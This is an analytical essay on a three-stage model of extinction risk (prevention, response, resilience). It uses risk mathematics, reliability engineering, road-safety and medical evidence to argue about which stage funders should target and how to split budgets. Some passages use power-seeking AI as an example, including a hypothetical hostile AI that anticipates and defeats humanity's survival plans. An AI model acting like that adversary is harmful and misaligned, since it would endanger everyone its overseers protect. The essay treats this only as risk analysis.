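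This is no accident of the chosen numbers. The derivative of p with respect to a stage probability is the rate at which p changes as that probability changes. For the three stages it is

∂p/∂c = g·e = p/c,  ∂p/∂g = c·e = p/g,  ∂p/∂e = c·g = p/e.

Each derivative is p divided by that stage's probability, so the stage with the smallest probability has the largest derivative. The derivatives are 0.05 for the origin, 0.1 for scaling and 0.02 for the endgame. Multiplying each by a cut of 0.05 gives reductions in p of 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.001. These match the table exactly because p is linear in each stage probability when the other two are fixed.

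A catastrophe starts in 200 of the thousand centuries and becomes global in 20. Lowering the endgame probability by one percentage point affects only those 20, so it avoids 0.2 extinctions. Lowering the scaling probability by one point affects all 200, so it prevents two global catastrophes, one of which would have ended in extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the general point that a given absolute change in one probability affects extinction risk more when the other two are large.

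The derivatives also show that a stage with a higher probability does not offer more to gain, even though its probability can fall further. The endgame probability can fall by 50 points, each worth 0.02 points of total risk, and 50 × 0.02 = 1. The scaling probability can fall by only 10 points, but each is worth 0.1, and 10 × 0.1 = 1. Reducing either probability to zero would therefore remove the whole 1% risk.

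Always working on the stage with the lowest probability would be just as mistaken. A five-point cut is a much larger proportional reduction at the scaling stage than in the endgame, so the comparison is between a large achievement and a modest one. If g were 1%, nobody could lower it by five points.

### Importance measures in reliability engineering

Reliability engineers study how failures of parts combine to make a whole system fail, and they measure how much each part matters in several ways. Rausand lists six of these measures in *System Reliability Theory* and warns that the literature does not always define them consistently. Two of them capture the difference between absolute and proportional cuts.

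*Birnbaum importance* is the probability that a system fails if a given part is certain to fail, minus the probability that it fails if that part cannot fail. Here, each defence is a part, and its failure probability is its chance of failing once the danger has reached it. The probability of extinction would be 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.02 if resilience were certain to fail, and zero if it could not fail. The Birnbaum importance of resilience, the defence at the endgame stage, is therefore 0.02, the same as the derivative.

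*Fussell-Vesely importance* is defined using minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of events that together cause the failure, none of which is superfluous. Extinction requires all three stages, so in a fault tree they meet at a single "and" gate. The software company PTC notes in *Fussell-Vesely Importance* that such a tree has only one minimal cut set, containing every event. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance Measure* defines an event's importance as the probability that some cut set containing it occurs, divided by the probability that the system fails. Here the only cut set is the whole chain, so both probabilities equal the probability of extinction, p, and every stage has an importance of p/p = 1.

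| Stage | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Increase in p if the defence disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 20% | 0.05 | 1 | 5 times |
| Scaling | 10% | 0.10 | 1 | 10 times |
| Endgame | 50% | 0.02 | 1 | 2 times |

Neither Fussell-Vesely importance nor Birnbaum importance ranks the most probable stage above the others. Fussell-Vesely importance is equal for all three stages, as in the halving argument, because the disaster requires each of them. Birnbaum importance ranks them in reverse order of probability.

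The heuristic also overlooks how much risk would rise if a defence were lost, which the last column of the table shows. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), writing for the American nuclear regulator, distinguished a feature's importance for reducing risk further from its importance for keeping risk at its present level. In the running example, response stops nine catastrophes out of ten. Without it, g would rise to 100% and p would rise from 1% to 10%. Losing resilience, which already fails half the time, would only double p to 2%. A low stage probability may therefore be a sign of a defence worth protecting. Moving money from response to resilience because the scaling stage looked safe could do far more harm than good.

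### Haddon's argument about road deaths

The physician William Haddon made a related argument about injuries half a century before the three-stage model. In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, from about 1967, he divided the path to a road death into three phases. Drunkenness or a burst tyre makes a crash more likely, the design of the car and the road determines who gets hurt, and medical care affects whether the injured survive.

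Haddon was arguing against people who thought only about preventing crashes. He credited Hugh De Haven with changing that view. De Haven, a First World War pilot, had survived a serious crash and wondered why others had died in much milder ones. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. He concluded that most of the deaths might be preventable even in crashes that nobody could prevent.

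A few years later, Haddon gave the clearest statement of the principle in *Why the Issue Is Loss Reduction Rather than Only Crash Prevention* (1970). Haddon saw no reason why priorities for reducing losses "must parallel the rank of causes". Haddon's *Reducing Truck and Bus Losses* (1971) applied the principle to heavy vehicles and added that a mix of measures was necessary.

In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Baker and Haddon (1974) wanted to give priority to whatever would reduce injuries most, rather than to the leading causes. They reported that between half and three-quarters of the drivers who apparently caused the crashes that killed them had been drinking. A ranking of causes would therefore put alcohol near the top and suggest a campaign against drunk driving. But airbags and good guardrails save lives whether the crash began with a drunk driver, a suicidal one, a brake failure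 or an icy road.

Suppose, for illustration, that 600 of every 1,000 road deaths result from drunk driving. A campaign that prevents a tenth of those crashes saves 60 lives. A new car interior that halves the chance of dying in any crash saves 500, including 300 people in crashes that drunk drivers caused. The interior prevents more drunk-driving deaths than the campaign, although it has nothing to do with alcohol. Haddon could draw on preliminary research suggesting that steering columns designed to absorb crash energy were reducing drivers' injuries and deaths by 70% to 80%.

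Road safety only partly matches the three-stage model. Drink, ice or a burst tyre can each start a crash, whereas a catastrophe has to pass every stage to end in extinction. Haddon also based his case on how well particular measures worked, not on a product of probabilities. But in both cases, how much a factor contributes to a harm is different from how much of the harm a given measure would remove. Road safety researchers can measure the second quantity by counting deaths before and after a change. Nobody can do that for extinction, so any proportional reduction in the risk has to be estimated.

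Polio comes closer to a chain of stages. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon observed that health officials who focused on behaviour would still be closing swimming pools to keep children away from the virus. Vaccination worked better and did not require anyone to keep changing their habits. It acts at a later stage and reduced a probability that was already very low. Haddon had noted in earlier work that considerably fewer than one in a thousand people who swallowed the virus developed clinical polio. In an epidemic the chance of swallowing it was presumably much higher, so the largest-risk heuristic would have favoured closing the pools over vaccination.

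### Merging and splitting the stages

Another objection to the heuristic is that its advice can change when an analyst describes the same danger differently. This objection doesn't depend on how effective any measure is.

In the running example, scaling and the endgame can be merged into one stage, "the catastrophe causes extinction, given that it has started", with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The chain now has two stages, at 20% and 5%, and p is still 1%. But the origin stage now has the highest probability, so following the heuristic means choosing prevention instead of resilience, even though only the division into stages has changed.

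Splitting a stage can have a similar effect. Suppose the danger is a laboratory accident, and the 20% for the origin stage combines an 80% chance that some laboratory works with a suitable pathogen and a 25% chance that it then escapes and causes an outbreak. The chain becomes 80%, 25%, 10% and 50%, and the highest number is now in the first part of the origin stage. Each part of a divided stage is at least as probable as the whole, so a stage can look worse just because it is described in more detail. An analyst could make any of the three stages supply the highest number by splitting it in a suitable way.

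The problem arises with real estimates too. Among the first four steps of Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, the highest probability is the 80% chance of strong incentives to build and deploy such systems, given that doing so is possible and affordable. But an equally reasonable version of the argument could combine those two steps into one, with a probability of 65% × 80% = 52%. The highest probability would then be the 65% chance that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways. A funder who targets the step with the highest probability would switch from commercial incentives to the behavior of AI systems only because two steps were combined.

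The three stages are not entirely arbitrary, because prevention, response and resilience are different activities, although the boundaries between them aren't sharp. Agreeing on fixed boundaries would stop the advice from shifting, but it would give no reason to follow the advice, since halving the probability of any one of the agreed stages would still have the same effect on p.

Analysts who compare measures by the fraction of a stage's probability they remove will get the same answer however the chain is divided. Cotton-Barratt remarked in the interview that halving one step halves the overall risk whether there are three steps or nine. Absolute reductions are less reliable because they depend on where the stage boundaries are drawn. A food reserve that lowers e from 50% to 45% takes five percentage points off the endgame but only half a point off the merged stage, which falls from 5%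 to 4.5%. In both descriptions the reserve removes a tenth of the stage's probability, and p falls from 1% to 0.9%. Birnbaum importance also changes with the boundaries, from 0.02 for the endgame alone to 0.2 for the merged stage.

### Equal value and unequal cost

The argument shows which reductions are worth the same, but not what they would cost or whether anyone knows how to achieve them. Baker and Haddon stressed the question of cost. They pointed out that, contrary to a common saying, saving one life does not make a safety measure worth it if the same money could save more than one.

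They also gave an example of a plausible measure that achieved nothing. A national television campaign to persuade Americans to wear seat belts would have cost about seven million dollars. Researchers first tested it in a town with two cable systems, showing the messages on only one. The viewers who saw the messages did not wear their belts any more often.

Choosing between stages therefore requires estimating what a given sum would achieve at each. Suppose ten million dollars could lower either g from 10% to 8%, a proportional reduction of a fifth, or e from 50% to 35%, a reduction of three-tenths. Spending it on the endgame would be better, because p would fall to 0.7% instead of 0.8%. The largest-risk heuristic would pick the right stage, but only because the money happens to produce a larger proportional reduction there. If the same sum could lower e only to 45%, p would be 0.9%, and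 spending on scaling would be better even though the initial endgame probability is still five times the scaling probability.

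## How hard it is to halve a large or a small probability

Halving any stage's probability halves the total risk, whatever the starting probability, but the starting probability might indicate how hard the halving will be. In the interview with Koehler and colleagues, Cotton-Barratt argued that a probability close to 100% is hard to halve. A lot of work might bring a 10% stage down to 5%, but might only bring a 99.99% stage down to 99.98%. The second change doubles the chance of being safe at that stage, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but lowers the risk of extinction by only a hundredth of one percent.

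Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly say in their paper that reducing a probability from close to 100% to 50% may be much harder than halving a smaller one. The formula p = c·g·e doesn't imply this, so the claim needs other support. Cotton-Barratt supported it with an example using dice.

### Ten-sided dice

Suppose that a catastrophe passes some stage unless five ten-sided dice all come up one. The chance of five ones is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so the catastrophe passes with a probability of 99.999%. Now suppose that a safety measure allows one of the dice to come up any number from one to five. The chance of safety rises fivefold, but the catastrophe still passes with a probability of 99.995%. Removing that die altogether would only lower the probability to 99.99%.

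Cotton-Barratt called such an outcome overdetermined. Any one bad die is enough to cause it, so if one is fixed, the other four can still cause it. Halving the probability by improving all the dice equally would require raising each die's chance of a good roll from 10% to about 87%.

His second example is a stage that is almost always safe. The catastrophe passes only if four of the dice come up ten and the fifth comes up nine or ten, which has a probability of 0.1⁴ × 0.2 = 0.002%. If a safety measure changes the fifth die so that only a ten is bad, the probability falls to 0.001%. This measure halves the risk by changing one face of one die, whereas the earlier one changed four faces and barely reduced the risk.

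In the terms used for burglars and tyres, the near-certain stage consists of dangers in parallel, and the very safe stage consists of steps in series. Cotton-Barratt's real-world example of a safe stage was a laboratory, where a pathogen has to get out of a sealed container and then the negative pressure that keeps air from flowing out of the room has to fail. He thought every extinction risk must have at least one fairly safe stage, because humanity doesn't die out in an ordinary week.

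### Equal shifts in log odds

Cotton-Barratt generalised from the dice by measuring probabilities in log odds. An event with probability p has *odds* of p/(1−p), so a probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 3 to 2. The *log odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 0.41. They are zero at a probability of 50%, and go to minus infinity as p approaches 0 and to plus infinity as p approaches 1.

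The log-odds scale stretches both ends of the probability range. Cotton-Barratt's intuition was that moving from 1% to 2% is a bit like moving from 10% to 20%, from 80% to 90%, or from 98% to 99%. These moves are 1, 10, 10 and 1 in percentage points, but 0.70, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.70 in log odds, which fits the intuition much better.

Now assume that a given amount of effort lowers the log odds of any stage by the same small amount, d. If L = ln(p/(1−p)), then

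dL/dp = 1/(p(1−p)),

so lowering L by d lowers p by about p(1−p)·d. Dividing by p gives the proportional reduction:

proportional reduction ≈ (1−p)·d.

The factor 1−p is the chance that the defence already holds. On this assumption, extra effort helps most at defences that usually work and very little at those that almost never do. The table gives the reduction for d = 0.1 and the total shift needed to halve each probability, which is ln((2−p)/(1−p)).

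| Starting probability | Proportional reduction for d = 0.1 | Shift needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 9.9% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1% | 2.40 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 4.62 |
| 99.99% | 0.001% | 9.21 |

Halving a 99% stage takes more than six times the shift that halves a 1% stage. But the shifts in the top two rows are nearly the same, so there is almost no reason to prefer a 0.01% stage to a 1% stage. Koehler had wondered whether the argument favours making the first defence so strong that even a medium-sized catastrophe becomes extremely unlikely. Cotton-Barratt thought it gives a reason to avoid stages where disaster is overdetermined, but no particular reason to seek out stages where safety is overdetermined.

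In the running example, a shift of 0.1 cuts the origin probability (20%) by about 8%, the scaling probability (10%) by 9% and the endgame probability (50%) by 5%. The total risk of 1% falls to roughly 0.92%, 0.91% or 0.95%, respectively. The shift reduces total risk least when applied to the endgame, but the reduction is still more than half of what it achieves at either of the other stages.

The assumption that equal effort shifts log odds equally can't hold for every description of the same danger. Suppose again that scaling and the endgame merge into one stage with a probability of 5%. A project that lowers the endgame's log odds by 0.1 reduces its probability, e, from 50% to 47.5%, so the merged stage's probability falls to 4.75%. Applying the assumption directly to the merged stage would instead give about 4.5%, nearly twice the reduction. The assumption is therefore at best a rough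 guide, most useful where a stage corresponds to a real defence that people can work on.

### What medicine suggests

Cotton-Barratt was asked whether his claim was a mathematical fact or a claim about how the world works. He said it was somewhere in the middle, a matter of "broad patterns in things" and definitely not pure mathematics. Nobody can test such a pattern on extinction, but medicine offers a rough analogue, because doctors give the same treatment to patients whose risks differ widely.

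Medical researchers disagree about which measure of a treatment's effect stays the same across groups of patients. One candidate is the odds ratio, the odds with treatment divided by the odds without it. If the odds ratio is constant, the treatment shifts the log odds by the same amount at any starting risk. The other main candidate is the risk ratio, the probability with treatment divided by the probability without it. If the risk ratio is constant, the treatment reduces any starting risk by the same proportion, and a 99% stage would be as good a target as a 1% stage.

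*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) uses data in which drugs for high blood pressure cut the five-year risk of a stroke by 40%, both in patients whose risk was 1.5% and in patients whose risk was 20%. The risk ratio was 0.6 in both groups, while the odds ratio was 0.60 in the first and 0.55 in the second. This counts only slightly against the log-odds assumption, because a constant odds ratio of 0.6 would have lowered the second group's risk from 20% to 13% instead of 12%.

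Rhodes, Turner and Higgins (2015), in *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis*, made a much larger comparison, using 3,873 sets of medical studies with yes-or-no outcomes. They also found little difference between odds ratios and risk ratios, with results varying from study to study about equally on both measures. Results were least consistent when expressed as differences in percentage points, which is one more reason to distrust absolute reductions.

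The two assumptions give clearly different results only at high probabilities. For a patient with a 90% risk, a constant risk ratio of 0.6 lowers the risk to 54%, while a constant odds ratio of 0.6 lowers it only to 84%. Data are scarce at such high risks. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, note that trials usually exclude the most severely ill. They derived a constant odds ratio by combining a standard dose-response curve with a logistic model, in which the drug's effect adds to the log odds. In their model, patients at moderate risk gain the most and those at the highest risk gain little or nothing. They acknowledge that the result depends strongly on the models they chose. A logistic model of this kind comes close to assuming a constant odds ratio from the start.

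Another argument for the odds ratio is that it is "portable". *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports Doi and colleagues' reasoning that a single odds ratio can hold across populations with very different starting risks, whereas a single risk ratio can't, because no probability can exceed 100%. This argument applies to things that raise a risk, since nothing can triple a probability of 50%, but not to interventions that halve a risk, since any probability can be halved.

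The choice may depend on how a measure works. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) considers treatments that prevent an outcome in some people regardless of what would otherwise have caused it. Such a treatment reduces risk by the same proportion in two groups, however much their starting risks differ, if it protects the same share of people in each, if being protected is unrelated to a person's other risks, and if the treatment never causes the outcome.

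The dice can represent this kind of measure too, if we add a coin toss. If all five bad dice stay as they are, but everyone survives when the coin lands heads, the probability of disaster drops from 99.999% to just under 50%. A near-certain stage is hard to improve if people have to block the routes to disaster one at a time, but a single barrier that works against all the routes can halve its probability, provided that someone can build it.

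### When a probability is high because nobody has tried

One of Cotton-Barratt's own examples, an engineered pandemic, supports Koehler's objection that a probability may be high only because little effort has gone into reducing it. If governments had worked hard to keep terrorists away from dangerous pathogens but had funded no technical work on slowing an engineered outbreak, the chance that an attack becomes a global catastrophe might be high but fairly easy to reduce.

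The strength of this objection depends on how quickly returns fall as effort accumulates. In an essay on setting research priorities, Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", under which each doubling of total resources in a field with many different problems produces roughly the same amount of progress. As one example, he notes that the number of drugs approved each year in the United States has stayed roughly level while spending has grown exponentially, although he grants that other causes may contribute.

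The theoretical case, which Cotton-Barratt set out in a companion essay, assumes that the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems aren't systematically more or less valuable. About as many problems would then cost between one and two million dollars to solve as between two and four million, so solving the second group would cost twice as much for the same benefit.

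Suppose that progress at a stage means a shift in its log odds, an extra assumption that the essays don't make. If people have already spent R on a stage, a small additional sum buys a shift proportional to 1/R, and the proportional reduction in risk per dollar is proportional to

(1−p)/R.

A dollar then does more good at a neglected stage but less at a nearly certain one. If one stage has a probability of 10%, and another has a probability of 50% but has received a tenth as much money, a dollar does more than five times as much good at the second, so Koehler's objection clearly holds in this case. If the second stage's probability is 99% instead, a dollar there does only a ninth as much good as at the first. The 99% stage would have to have received about a ninetieth as much money as the 10% stage for a dollar to do equal good at both.

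The formula is unreliable for stages on which people have spent almost nothing, since it gives an infinite return when R is zero. Cotton-Barratt says that the law does not hold at the start of a field, where returns may be higher than logarithmic, or near the end, where they may be lower. The law also fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others.

Cotton-Barratt suggests a different model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* for a single problem that might take any amount of work. It starts from complete ignorance about the scale of the difficulty and then takes account of the effort that has already failed. In this model, the next doubling of effort has the same chance of solving the problem whether people have spent a million dollars or a billion. Doubling the million costs a thousand times less, which again favours neglected stages. But the model doesn't provide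 the size of that chance, which Cotton-Barratt hopes to estimate from problems that people have solved in the past. That estimate could be too high, because it leaves out the problems that nobody solved.

Lizka Vaintrob makes a more general criticism in *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay about back-of-the-envelope estimates of a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. She accepts that returns are often roughly logarithmic but warns that some approaches can solve only a small part of a problem, however much money they receive. For instance, she doubts that any amount of technical research on aligning AI systems could bring the risk of rogue AI making the Earth uninhabitable close to zero. Extra work on a stage might therefore do little to reduce its probability, even if the stage is neglected.

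Vaintrob also thinks that people easily exaggerate neglect, because they count only the work that carries a particular label or don't know that others have already tried an approach and given up. Farmers, engineers and doctors all maintain abilities that survivors of a global catastrophe would need, even if few people describe their job as preventing extinction after one. Koehler's objection is therefore strongest when someone can name a workable measure that nobody has funded, and weaker when the only evidence of neglect is a small budget.

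### An asteroid and a hostile AI

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate their claim with a large asteroid impact. If the impact causes a catastrophe, it will very probably be a global one, so g is close to 1. They consider it prohibitively hard to reduce g by much and recommend spending on the other two stages instead, by finding and deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food production for the aftermath.

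The advice is sensible, but part of it depends on definitions. Response includes work done in advance, which the paper calls particularly important for risks that are global from the start, so a food reserve could belong to either of the later layers. It lowers g if it keeps a dark year from becoming a threat to civilisation, and e if it keeps the survivors of such a catastrophe alive. An analyst who puts all food measures under resilience will find little left to do about g, while one who puts some of them under response may find that g isn't so close to 1. It is more certain that emergency action after the impact can't do much to keep the damage small, because the damage is already worldwide.

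In Cotton-Barratt's cartoon of a hostile AI, the near-certain stage is the endgame. The 2020 paper notes that such an adversary can anticipate plans for survival and respond to them. Unlike an asteroid, it can look for a shelter. Effort at this stage would therefore be less effective, both because 1−p is small and because the shift d would be smaller than the same effort would produce against a passive danger.

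But Cotton-Barratt suspected that only a small fraction of the bad outcomes from AI would look like the cartoon, and the AI experts' forecasts in 2022 implied an endgame probability of about 25%, far below 99%. At 25%, under the log-odds assumption, lowering the log-odds by 0.1 gives a respectable relative reduction in the probability of about 7%.

However, an average probability can hide cases in which extinction is nearly certain. Suppose that a quarter of global AI catastrophes would resemble the cartoon, with a 99% chance of extinction, and that the rest would have a 1% chance. The overall endgame probability would then be 25.5%. A shift of 0.1 in both groups would lower it by only 0.4%, because nearly all the risk comes from cases that the effort barely affects.

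Cotton-Barratt also told Koehler that he thought work on a stage nobody has ever seen could still be a good bet. In his view, the possibility that disaster there is overdetermined made the bet only modestly worse, as long as there was a good chance that it wasn't. In the invented numbers that chance is 75%, but the possibility of overdetermination still makes the bet much worse. The bet looks much better if the cases that people can influence carry a larger share of the risk.

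### When the largest stage is the best target

Under the log-odds assumption, a small project at a stage with probability p₁ beats one at a stage with probability p₂ if

(1−p₁)·d₁ > (1−p₂)·d₂,

where d₁ and d₂ are the shifts that the same money would buy. Compared with a 10% stage, a 50% stage needs a shift 1.8 times as large, a 90% stage needs one 9 times as large, and a 99% stage needs one 90 times as large.

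Differences in neglect, or in the quality of the available projects, could easily exceed a factor of 1.8, so Cotton-Barratt's argument is only a weak reason not to work on a stage at 50%. In the earlier example, ten million dollars could lower either e from 50% to 35% or g from 10% to 8%. The first is a shift of 0.62 in log odds, about two and a half times the second shift of 0.25, and the endgame was the better choice.

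A near-certain stage can also be the best target if one barrier would stop the catastrophe whichever way it developed. After an asteroid impact, crops might fail from darkness, cold or drought. Measures against drought alone would achieve little if darkness would kill the crops anyway, but a food source that needed no sunlight or warmth and little water would work in all three cases.

Whether a stage is worth funding also depends on the size of the programme. Halving a 99% probability takes a shift of 4.6 in log-odds, but halving it again takes only 1.1, because the probability is already below 50%. Early projects may therefore look almost worthless even if the whole programme would succeed. A funder who can pay for the whole programme should judge it by its final effect on p. If a funder can pay for only the first step and no one is likely to fund the rest, the money would usually do more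 good at another stage.

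## Dividing a budget between the stages

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that if the defence at each stage has a decent chance of stopping a danger, a sufficiently large budget should be split among all three stages. They argue that returns diminish within each stage because people tend to fund the cheapest and most effective measures first. After the easy work on prevention is done, the next dollar may do as much good on response. A small budget may run out before that point, so they think funding all three stages tends to be best only for those who can spend a lot.

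The paper doesn't specify how much counts as "a lot", because it doesn't assume any particular relation between money and the three probabilities. It suggests that assuming one could be valuable, and even a very simple assumption gives a definite threshold.

### Equal proportional returns

Taking logarithms turns the product p = c·g·e into a sum:

ln p = ln c + ln g + ln e.

The logarithm of p falls whenever p falls, so the split that makes this sum smallest also makes the risk smallest. If work on one stage leaves the other two unchanged, spending on prevention affects only the first term, spending on response only the second, and spending on resilience only the third. A small change in a number's logarithm approximately equals the proportional change in the number. For example, lowering c from 20% to 19.8% reduces it by 1% and lowers ln c by about 0.01.

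Now suppose that an extra million dollars would reduce c by 2% or g by 1%. Moving a million from response to prevention would raise g by about 1% and lower c by about 2%, so p would fall by about 1%. The funder can go on gaining in this way until the two returns are equal. At the best split, every funded stage gives the same proportional reduction per extra dollar, and no unfunded stage would give more for its first dollar. In symbols, if x, y and z are the sums spent on prevention, response and resilience, and all three are positive, then

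−c′(x)/c(x) = −g′(y)/g(y) = −e′(z)/e(z),

where the dash marks the rate at which each probability changes as spending rises.

### A worked budget

Suppose that spending x on a stage multiplies its probability by b/(b+x), where b is the cost of the first halving. The second halving then costs 2b and the third 4b. Let b be $10 billion for prevention, $20 billion for response and $60 billion for resilience, and keep the running example's starting probabilities of 20%, 10% and 50%.

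With this curve, an extra billion reduces a stage's probability by a proportion of about 1/(b + x), so the best split makes b + x the same at every funded stage. When b is 10, 20 and 60 at the three stages, the money goes first to the stage where b is 10. The next stage gets money only after b + x at the first reaches 20, and the last only after b + x at the other two reaches 60. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) derives a formula of the same form for several separate risks.

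A budget of 10 therefore all goes to prevention, which halves c and lowers p to 0.5%. With 40, the water settles at a height of 35, so prevention gets 25 and response gets 15. The risk is then

p = 0.01 × 10/35 × 20/35 ≈ 0.0016.

If all 40 went to resilience because the endgame has the highest stage probability, p would be 0.01 × 60/100 = 0.006, more than 3.5 times as high.

| Budget | Prevention | Response | Resilience | p |
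|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 40 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 0.16% |
| 90 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0.056% |
| 120 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0.035% |
| 300 | 120 | 110 | 70 | 0.0055% |

Resilience gets no money until the budget passes 90. Splitting a smaller budget evenly would be a mistake. With a budget of 40, for example, three equal shares would leave p at 0.21%, slightly worse than the 0.20% from spending everything on prevention.

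Just above the threshold, funding the third layer, resilience, lowers the risk only slightly. With a budget of 120, splitting the money 65 to 55 between the other two layers gives a risk of 0.0356%, compared with 0.0350% for the best split. With a budget of 300, leaving resilience out gives a risk of 0.0073% instead of 0.0055%, about a third higher. These results support the advice to fund all three layers, but only weakly for budgets near the threshold.

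Real projects are also less smooth than this curve, since half a shelter may protect nobody. If the first 20 spent on resilience buys nothing and the curve begins only after that, the budget at which resilience deserves any money rises from 90 to about 236. At that point, the best amount to spend on it jumps from zero to about 62. A funder in this position should therefore spend either a substantial amount on resilience or nothing.

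### What the cost curves assume

The best split does not depend on the starting probabilities. If the origin stage had started at 50% and the endgame at 20%, the best split of 40 would still be 25, 15 and 0, since the starting values are constants in the sum of logarithms. This holds only because the assumed curve multiplies any starting probability by the same fraction.

The curve has some theoretical support from the law of logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of resources brings the same progress. Cotton-Barratt combines this law with the assumption that the effects of breakthroughs multiply to explain why manufacturing costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. Under that assumption, two discoveries that would each halve the cost would together cut it to a quarter. If the effects of safety discoveries also multiply, each doubling of total spending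 should cut a stage's probability by a fixed proportion. On the b/(b+x) curve, each doubling roughly halves the probability once spending is high. The argument gives no reason to expect the proportion to be exactly one half, or to be the same at every stage.

Starting probabilities do matter if the money acts on the odds instead, as in Cotton-Barratt's argument about near-certain stages. Suppose that spending x multiplies a stage's odds by b/(b+x). If the stage starts at probability s, a little algebra shows that its probability is multiplied by

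B/(B+x), where B = b/(1−s).

The curve has the same shape, but the first halving of the probability now costs B instead of b. If b is still 10 for prevention, 20 for response and 60 for resilience, B is 12.5, 22.2 and 120. The best split of a budget of 40 barely changes, with 24.9 going to prevention and 15.1 to response, but resilience now gets nothing until the budget passes about 205. For a stage that starts at 99%, B is a hundred times b, so the best split may give that stage no money even when the budget is large.

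Economists who study computer security have used several such curves. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Their first family of curves includes b/(b+x). In their second, spending z turns a starting probability v into

v^(αz+1),

where α measures how productive the spending is. Very high probabilities are extremely expensive to reduce on this curve, and Gordon and Loeb use it to show that a firm may do better to protect moderately vulnerable information than the most vulnerable.

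In the second family, diminishing returns in the ordinary sense are not enough to justify spreading money across stages. Each extra dollar lowers a stage's probability by fewer percentage points than the last, but by the same proportion, because the logarithm of the probability falls linearly with spending. Every halving at a given stage therefore costs the same, and a funder should put the whole budget, however large, into the stage where halvings are cheapest. If α were the same for all three stages of the running example, that stage would be scaling, which has the *lowest* starting probability. With αz = 0.4, for instance, spending on scaling lowers p to 0.40%, while the same spending on the endgame lowers it only to 0.76%.

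Defence in depth therefore requires each halving of the probability at a stage to cost more than the previous one. Diminishing returns in percentage points are not enough. Rising costs seem likely where people run out of good ideas, but less likely where they can keep adding similar, independent barriers at a constant price.

It is also possible to assume the opposite, that high probabilities are easier to reduce. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) does this in a budget for a hypothetical appliance manufacturer, where the most vulnerable information is the easiest to protect because nobody has yet taken the simple precautions. In this example, a million dollars halves a 20% chance of a breach but cuts an 80% chance to 10%. If the stages of a catastrophe behaved like this, a high probability would be a reason to spend more on a stage, as Koehler suspected. Nobody has measured how spending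 changes these probabilities for extinction risk, so a funder has to judge the effect from the particular projects on offer.

### The next donation

The split of 25, 15 and 0 is the best use of a total of 40 when nobody has spent anything yet, but donors usually arrive later. Suppose governments have already spent 100 on prevention, 100 on response and nothing on resilience. The values of b + x are then 110, 120 and 60, so the next dollar reduces risk almost twice as much at resilience as at prevention, even though the first halving costs six times as much at resilience. A donor who copied the original split would give nothing to resilience, where the money would reduce risk most.

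A small donor should normally choose one stage. *The one charity theorem* proves this for charities in general. A small gift hardly changes the returns, so all of it should go wherever the first dollar does the most good. For example, a thousand dollars doesn't noticeably change the returns at a stage that has already received billions. Society can still end up with a mixed portfolio if thousands of donors each support one project and later donors take account of what earlier ones funded.

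A commenter on *effective altruism and free riding*, a post on an online forum for people who try to do the most good with their resources, suggested that donors first ask how the whole world should ideally divide its effort. They would then fund whatever falls furthest short of that ideal, with some allowance for their own strengths. For the b/(b+x) curve, this gives the same answer as comparing what the next dollar would do at each stage, provided that the donor measures the shortfall in dollars and not as a percentage. If others have spent 20 on prevention, none on response and 20 on resilience, the ideal split of their 40 shows a shortfall of 5 at prevention and 15 at response. Response also has the lowest value of b + x, so the next dollar does most there.

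Both methods are harder to apply when other funders react. Todd (2018), in *Doing good together*, describes a research institute that is short of $100,000. Other donors would probably have filled the gap eventually, so a gift does less for the institute than its average cost-effectiveness might suggest to a donor who treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. But the gift also frees those other donors to fund something else.

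The same thing can happen between stages. Suppose a large foundation divides 40 in the best way between prevention (25) and response (15), and a second funder adds 5 to response. If the foundation adjusts, it will move 2.5 from response to prevention, and the combined 45 will again have the best split, so it makes no difference which of the two stages the second funder chose. But if the 5 goes to resilience, the foundation has no money there to withdraw. The risk then falls by 7.7%, whereas the best use of the 5 would have cut it by 12.9%.

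This is a reason to be cautious about filling gaps left by another funder. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* argues that small donors should support what the large funder Open Philanthropy neglects. A commenter thought this seemed uncooperative and asked whether the larger funder might have good reasons that the small donor was unthinkingly working against. The foundation in the example has a good reason to leave out resilience, because halving the probability at that stage is expensive. A gap is worth filling if the other funder has overlooked it or holds different values, but the budget alone doesn't show why the gap exists.

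The best division also depends on how much others will spend in the future. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the value of extra work is roughly proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work the problem will receive before people need the solution. He used this to compare safety research for an early scenario, in which human-level AI arrived within twenty years, and a late one, in which it took between twenty and seventy. The median guesses of a few colleagues were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. By these guesses, an extra unit of work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as one on the late scenario (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

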